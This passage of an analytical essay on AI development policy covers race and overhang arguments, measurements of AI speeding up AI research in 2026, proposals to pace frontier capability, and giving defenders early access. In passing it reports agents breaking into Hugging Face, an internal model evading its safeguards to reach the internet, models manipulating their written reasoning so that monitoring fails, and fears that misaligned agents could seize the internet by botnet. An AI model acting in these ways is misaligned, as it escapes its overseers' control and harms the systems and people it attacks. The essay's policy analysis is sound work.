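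Suppose that going at full speed brings the danger forward by d months, and that the leader later wins back p months by using up its lead. If a late month is worth v times as much as an early one, the trade is worthwhile when

p × v > d.

If the developers lose 24 months early and win back 24 later, the trade is worthwhile as long as late months are worth a little more than early ones. If rivals have cut the lead to three months by then, the developers can win back only three, so each late month has to be worth more than eight early ones. Late months might be worth that much for testing a dangerous model, which nobody can do before the model exists, but they can't be for work that takes a fixed number of years, such as training a generation of inspectors.

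Alexander listed three conditions and doubted all of them: developers must be able to establish a lead and keep it, a little time later must be worth a lot of time now, and everyone must do their part at the end. He noted that competitors had quickly matched OpenAI's models. He also cited Google's DeepMind, which was founded before OpenAI and had thought it was building a lead until OpenAI caught up. One alignment researcher told Alexander that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

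The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a company can use its lead for safety only by letting competitors catch up when its technology is most valuable. The race argument also supports fast research better than it supports early release. A product shows rivals what is possible and lets them copy some of it, so a company that cared most about its lead would reveal as little as it could. Release helps a company stay ahead only if the revenue outweighs the help it gives rivals.

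### Using up the easy gains

The compute argument is about how quickly AI would go from slightly dangerous to extremely dangerous. Alexander used IQ as a rough scale. People could probably cope with an AI of IQ 200 and learn a lot from it, but they might not cope with one of IQ 1,000, so they should want as much time as possible between the two. Capability depends on hardware and on the methods for using it. Hardware grows slowly and visibly, since a company that has spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for bigger ones. A new method can spread through existing computers almost at once.

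If hardware doubles every year and researchers have overlooked methods that would make it 16 times as effective, an AI that finds all of them in a few months gets the equivalent of four years of hardware growth. If people had found the methods earlier, the same increase would take four years, and others would probably notice someone buying that many chips. The overlooked methods are an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that could allow a sudden jump. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that many of its people thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be less unused computing power.

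Using up an overhang early slows later progress only if the easy methods run out and hardware growth stays slow. If each discovery leads to several more, early research won't exhaust the easy methods. Popular products like ChatGPT also make slow hardware growth less likely, because they give companies a reason to build more data centres and chipmakers a reason to design chips for large models. The same release can therefore use up one overhang while speeding up hardware growth.

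Christiano argues that if safety researchers avoid making AI more useful, people will underestimate it for longer, and progress will be slower now but more abrupt when they realise their mistake. He would much prefer powerful AI to arrive when the largest training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because developers would have less room to increase their spending. If nobody would ever spend more than $100 billion on a training run, they could increase it only tenfold rather than a hundredfold. In another essay he compares neglected research on AI agents to dry tinder and predicts that investing more in it now would significantly slow progress later.

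But Christiano claimed only that such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. If they cancel 80% of it, a 12-month delay still gains more than two months. His argument also relies on the belief that most effective safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, since some important failures appear only in such systems. Someone who thinks that slow, early theory matters more should give less weight to the overhang.

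Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, did give early work more weight. Altman sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* before publishing it, and Soares later published his comments. Soares did not believe that releasing a series of weak systems would help with problems that people get only one chance to solve. He also expected sharp changes in AI whatever the release schedule. In the first section's terms, he thought that release moved D forward while doing little for W or R.

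Soares also disputed that release was necessary for learning. He thought researchers could study the inner workings of the models they already had, and that if capabilities stopped advancing in 2023, they would have many years of alignment work to catch up on. He called the case for continuous deployment "a rationalization" for work that OpenAI's staff found enjoyable. The published document was a little more modest than the draft, which had said that deployment would "avoid" a situation in which people have only one shot. The final version said it would "minimize" such situations, and Altman added that safety had to progress faster relative to capability. Soares concluded that Altman had allowed for other views without changing his mind on the main disagreements.

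### Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

According to overhang arguments, a technology will leap forward when people stop holding it back. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for such leaps on behalf of AI Impacts, using several hundred graphs of technical progress from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. Each example had to show steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The rapid growth had to come from inputs that had improved during the pause, as chips might improve while a law forbade new AI models.

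The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers stopped breaking it in 1939, when industry turned to war, and made little progress until 1963. Private buyers had meanwhile become able to get jet engines, and someone put one in a car. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite back to the old trend, before pausing again. Very few people were trying to break the record, so a jet-powered car may have come late partly because nobody was willing to pay for one earlier.

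Other graphs had the expected shape, but for different reasons. The capacity of fibre-optic cables stalled and then recovered because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Heninger could not find usable figures on the cost of producing alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger concluded that the answer to the question in his title was no.

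AI Impacts also published Heninger's explanations, which he described as more speculative. Governments rarely lift a restriction completely. American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the suspension with strict guidelines the following year. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too, and AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips. Heninger still considered an overhang plausible for AI, but thought progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause.

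These findings weaken the overhang argument less than a search through hundreds of graphs might suggest. Most of the technologies never went through an outside pause, so they could not have shown a leap after one, and only a handful of cases test the argument. In the discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, readers proposed the US navy between the world wars as another example. The reply was that a navy's total tonnage depends mostly on the international situation, and that the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

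Heninger also studied bans, which are much stronger than a decision to delay one product. When a single product is delayed, chipmakers still have other customers and investors may not notice, so conditions for an overhang are better. But the delay is also smaller, so there is less to catch up on. AI can now help design its own successor, which none of the technologies he studied could do.

### What 2026 shows

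By 2026 laboratories had begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which bears on both the race argument and the compute argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with some independence) were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the company's research organisation. Until June the agents had done less work than the humans. OpenAI's earlier *How agents are transforming work* reported that median use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

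These numbers measure how much OpenAI uses agents, but heavy use doesn't guarantee useful work. The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came closer to measuring success. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that they failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for serving models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

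If agents speed up only some tasks, the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose agents instantly do half of a researcher's work. The other half still takes as long as before, so the researcher becomes only twice as fast. OpenAI made the same point in September, warning that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its measures of activity.

The best estimate of overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and measured progress with a combined index of benchmark scores. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had over the previous year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% confidence interval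 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This is evidence against the compute argument, under which several years of very fast research should have left few easy methods to find and made hardware the main limit on progress. At Anthropic, something other than hardware was making progress faster. OpenAI does expect computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, so hardware may yet become the limit, but by then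 the systems will be much more capable.

The public evidence about this acceleration is incomplete because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic thus shares the critics' worry that publicity speeds up rivals, at least when it comes to its own research methods.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either an older model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike much of AI research, the task was well defined and easy to score.

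People draw very different conclusions from these numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI more capable, less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such extrapolations rely too much on tidy benchmarks. One of them implied that by September the best AI could complete, four times out of five, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The figure from OpenAI's own work is about 12 minutes, so Naam calculated that the extrapolation was 133 times too high. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Both could be partly right, because an agent that is unreliable on long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time on short ones.

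Faster research also reduces the time a lead provides. Suppose a company is ahead by an amount of progress that used to take its rival six months. If both companies now advance twice as fast, the rival needs only three months to close the gap. The leader then has half as long to spend on safety, and it needs that time sooner. A leader could keep more of its advantage if its rivals speed up less than it does. Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* describes how this might happen, since a laboratory can use its newest model before anyone else and can afford to run many copies of it. That would help with the race argument's first condition. It would also give the leader a stronger reason to keep its best models to itself, so the race argument would support even less release.

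Postponing a product need not slow AI-assisted research inside the company, so the delay affects D mainly by reducing the revenue and investment that pay for the chips. Even restricting a model's use inside the company may not slow research much. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around Astra after early signs that it had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported in September that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in the week after the change, but that about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. In an essay published at about the same time as that report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

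## The case for slowing capability growth itself

Delaying a product may do little to slow the research behind it. By 2026, some AI company leaders were therefore talking less about release dates and more about capability growth itself. They proposed *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows without stopping it. Companies could keep releasing models and the public could keep learning from them, but society would have more time between capability levels.

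### What slower growth does to the response window

A danger often appears in a weak form before it arrives in full. Suppose the two are 12 months of progress apart at today's rate, and society needs 18 months to prepare. It will be six months late. If capability grows a third more slowly, the same progress takes 18 months and society is ready just in time. Writing K for the progress that separates the warning from the danger, and g for monthly growth as before, the response window is

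D − W = K / g.

Slowing capability growth lowers g, which widens the window between the warning (W) and the danger (D). A slowdown that begins after the warning delays only D. One that begins earlier also delays W, and the extra months before the warning help only people who can see the danger coming without it.

By the same formula, the window shrinks if AI speeds up AI research and developers don't slow down. If the whole frontier sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic, a 12-month window would shrink to just over six months. Developers who then halved their pace would return to roughly the rate of 2024 and 2025, which hardly anyone considered slow.

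### A request for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need the option to slow down to gain time, but each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

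*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list, copied on the first day, of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever. Pachocki also signed, along with several of Anthropic's founders and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed, though senior researchers were much better represented. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

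None of this committed anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

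The best argument for seeking a slowdown early is that it takes time to prepare one. If governments need two years to agree on how to inspect data centres, and they decide to slow down a year before a danger arrives, the decision comes too late.

The signatories did not say which tools they had in mind. Anthropic had been a little more specific in June. According to Scientific American, its rough model was international arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's condition for a pause was that several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, stop on the same terms.

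Nate Soares, whose objections to OpenAI's 2023 plans were similar, thought the July statement was far too soft. He disliked the phrase "may need" and doubted that security measures or oversight could constrain superintelligent machines that improve themselves. He thought any time gained should be used to avoid building such machines. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but defended it because it let people with very different estimates of the danger sign the same request.

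Sam Altman's position had also changed. For years he had defended early release as the way to give society time, but he now thought it might not give enough. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he says OpenAI helped shape the statement's language. OpenAI paused its model training after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

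### What the extra time is for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July statement and in September called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

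He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping to overcome legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

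Since 2023, advocates of a slowdown have had to explain how they would use the extra time. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Amodei writes that the idea "made little sense back then". The models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so slowing down to study them was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models show researchers a great deal about how alignment fails. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

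The history of alignment research partly supports him. OpenAI's main method for catching misbehaviour is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company saw the first promising results with such reasoning models in mid-2023. A pause in spring 2023 would have delayed both these models and the method, which depends on them. But the alignment researchers Scott Alexander consulted at the time had enough systems to study.

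Amodei's argument also applies only to time spent learning from models. Diplomats and inspectors don't need an advanced model to work out how one country could verify another's use of computing power. When the July signatories complained that the world had no tools for pacing, there had been more than three years in which to start building them. Amodei could reply that governments would have wasted a pause in 2023, because few of the people who had to act could yet see the danger. That is plausible for a six-month pause, but it is a claim about politics that doesn't depend on how much researchers could have learned from the models of 2023.

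Researchers will always learn more about dangerous systems from next year's models than from this year's, so a developer could put off every slowdown for the same reason. The best time to slow down is when models are similar enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying but still weak enough to contain. If Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is right, that time had come by September 2026, and the July incident suggests that containment was already unreliable.

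Pachocki gives a more technical reason for slowing down. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations, so they depend on testing and monitoring. But models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Models increasingly mix it with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise during training, which gives the models an incentive to make their reasoning look good. They are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it down. So R for adequate monitoring is growing while D comes closer.

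Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until shared safety standards exist, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he thinks that is the only way to stay at the frontier. His essay therefore also illustrates the pressure that the July signatories described.

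### Making a new model wait

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The fifth principle was to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

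The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could later make the wait much longer.

Researchers would not stop working during the wait, because they would still have the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them s times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of w days, they do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so the wait costs them

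w × (1 − 1/s)

days. If a new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 60-day wait costs 12 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs 30 days, and if it makes research ten times as fast, 54. A waiting period therefore costs little while new models help only slightly. It slows research most when each model would otherwise speed it up enormously, which is when people would most want a brake.

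Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the total effect of waiting periods with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that, from January 2027, every incremental improvement would have to wait 60 to 90 days. In the model, this delays AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland calls the assumption generous. He likes waiting periods but would make them longer.

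Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference from Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout, the same two milestones would be delayed by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise almost too small to discuss. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, the waits would total only 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter still because researchers would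 keep using the older models.

Anthropic also postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Landymore quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026). In Lifland's model, however, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate.

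Amodei is counting what Anthropic gives up to its rivals, while Lifland is estimating how far D moves when the company's other research continues. The delay may have done more to shorten R than to move D. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work, and the company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those fixes will protect the weights of future models from theft, though we can't tell from the number alone how many issues were serious.

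### Rivals and other countries

A danger arrives when the first developer reaches it, so a leader that slows down alone can delay it only until the next developer catches up. A company that leads by four weeks and stops for six delays the danger by four weeks at most and loses its lead. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

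OpenAI has also slowed down at times. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. But when companies stop at different times, each for its own reasons, the frontier slows by less than the sum of their delays, because a company that is still training can take the lead.

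The same reasoning applies between countries, and opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would overtake the United States. Amodei partly agrees. He calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would slow or restrain China in other ways.

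Whether that is enough depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for a year or two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models led open-weight models, many of them Chinese, by less than a year. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, but it suggests that American companies could not gain two years by slowing down unilaterally unless export controls also held China back. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

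So far the two governments have done much less than this. Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic had called within about a week of each other for international arrangements that could slow everyone down, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

### Who sets the pace

Some critics accept that AI should develop more slowly but don't want AI companies to decide how slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere and agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic, which was winning that race and preparing to go public, and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

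Karpf's most detailed objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine banks that refuse. Pay is also a problem, because evaluators who earn a fifth of what the people around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if its funders pay them competitive salaries, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

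METR's work at Anthropic gives this some support, because Anthropic decided how much of METR's most informative material the public could read. The November proposals would give evaluators a legal right of access, which answers part of Karpf's objection, but they do not settle who pays the evaluators or who decides what the public may read.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Audits and tests do cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so requiring them could benefit established developers. But Mowshowitz quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. An established company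 trying to protect itself would not usually take either position.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic will follow its own advice. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, arranged a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field so that others copy its safety practices, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

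A company's hypocrisy wouldn't disprove its argument for pacing, but it would be a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises. Amodei's request for outside verification rests on the same concern.

Competition law is another obstacle to a slowdown. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

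An agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly, even for safety, is much closer to what competition law forbids than one company's decision to adopt a 14-day wait. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of this difficulty, which is one reason for Amodei to move from voluntary steps to proposed legislation.

### Prohibition instead of pacing

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

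Pacing requires someone to choose a rate of capability growth and hope that D falls late enough. A prohibition makes D depend on whether society is ready, so a wrong guess about R can't leave society unprepared. But a prohibition works only if every capable developer obeys it for as long as the preparation takes, which becomes harder to ensure as training costs fall and more organisations can afford to break the rule.

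Häggström illustrates the case for stopping with a car in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, even though the driver should stop. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. The comparison is persuasive if developers can't tell how close they are to disaster. If tests can reveal the danger in time, slowing down helps, and developers don't have to stop until the tests detect it.

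The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risks "very small", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Pacing might be enough if alignment takes 18 months, but if it takes 15 years, no slowdown that companies have proposed would be nearly long enough.

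In November, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested something between the two, a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added, in a statement that Landymore quotes, that the limit could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. This would cap the level of capability, whereas a waiting period only slows its growth. According to Downes, the proposal tracks progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity does not directly show whether a model can break into a power station, so regulators would also need tests for particular dangers.

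Any of these policies would require ways to check who is training what. Someone who favors prohibition can therefore support the July statement as a first step. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, signed it and wrote that the world may soon urgently want either a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

### What pacing leaves alone

Slower capability growth affects only future models. Criminals can keep using the models that already exist, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Slowing the frontier therefore gives society no extra time to respond to the dangers these models already pose. If only the leading companies slow down, open-weight developers also catch up sooner, so the companies have less time to control access to each new capability before it appears in an open-weight model.

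Pacing doesn't shorten R by itself either. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers will still need two years, and it gains nothing from a slowdown unless it starts replacing them. Some defences also depend on better AI. If a tool for repairing software automatically needs a model 12 months ahead of today's, halving the speed of capability growth means the tool arrives after 24 months. The slowdown then delays the defence by as much as it delays the attack.

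Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure, stopping rogue agents in real time and inventing new protective measures. He does not think this excuses recklessness, and part of the work can begin with existing models. He thinks there is only a short time to tighten the security of critical systems, using the best models available.

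## The case for giving defenders access first

If critical systems need the best available models to protect them, as Pachocki argues, somebody has to decide who gets those models first. Some researchers and companies think this order matters more than how fast AI develops overall. They want each dangerous capability to reach the people who can build defences before it reaches everyone else. A power company could then use a new model to check its own software while criminals had only an older one. This policy makes the warning date W earlier for defenders and is meant to leave the danger date D unchanged.

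### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this head start an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer lasts from when a few people or organizations first have a capability until it is widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees that the threat is real but objects that restricting the frontier is very different from restricting a fixed level of capability. Only a handful of developers can afford to train frontier models, so governments can watch them. But any given level of capability, such as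 the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, soon becomes cheaper to reach, as GPT-3's did. Toner writes that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner illustrates where indefinite restriction would lead by imagining that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that real nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

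Toner still supports delaying the spread of a capability for a while, and suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for longer, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming. Some AI companies, for example, run trials to measure how much their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Toner thought in 2025 that the results for known pathogens were already clear enough that society should start preparing.

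A buffer of B months doesn't give every defender B months. If a group of defenders waits a months for access, and attackers need u months to put a widely available model to use, the group is ready in time when

B − a + u ≥ R.

If the buffer lasts six months, the group waits two months of it for access, and attackers need another month after it ends before they can use the model, the group has five months. That may be plenty for a software company with one flaw to repair, but a hospital that has to replace its old machines will probably need longer.

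The overall speed of AI still matters because followers that advance faster shorten the buffer, just as they shorten a leader's lead. Toner admits that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

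### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues call their three kinds of adaptation *avoidance* (discouraging a harmful use), *defence* (making it fail) and *remedy* (limiting the damage).

One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Governments can discourage the attempt by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders and getting better at detecting intruders early. To defend the grid, its operator can use AI to find and repair software flaws and share information about attacks with other operators. If the power fails anyway, hospitals with backup generators can keep treating patients, and a city that has practised restarting its grid will restore power sooner.

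The effects of these measures multiply. Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. If a country faces eight attempts a year, each with a 50% chance of causing $10 million of damage, it should expect to lose $40 million a year. Halving any one of these numbers would cut the expected loss to $20 million, and halving all three would cut it to $5 million.

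Most of this work doesn't require access to the new model. An operator needs a capable model to search its software for the flaws that such a model would find, but a hospital can buy a generator after a credible warning. Toner's examples include training for infrastructure companies, plans for recovering from a major attack, and stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. A developer that gives a few security teams access and tells everyone else nothing therefore wastes much of the buffer.

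### How soon others catch up

The defenders' head start ends when a rival or an open-weight developer matches the capability and makes it widely available. In cybersecurity, that happened within months in 2026.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and described the open-weight model as almost as good at coding and cybersecurity as the best public American models. Z.ai also gave trusted partners access first. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Anyone could download the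 weights by early September, so the delay lasted about three weeks at most.

How close GLM-5.3 came to the leading models depends on the test. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. By that measure it was about five months behind. It did less well in tests by the security firm Irregular. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leaders. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that on the research group Epoch AI's index of several cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models had stood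 six to seven months earlier.

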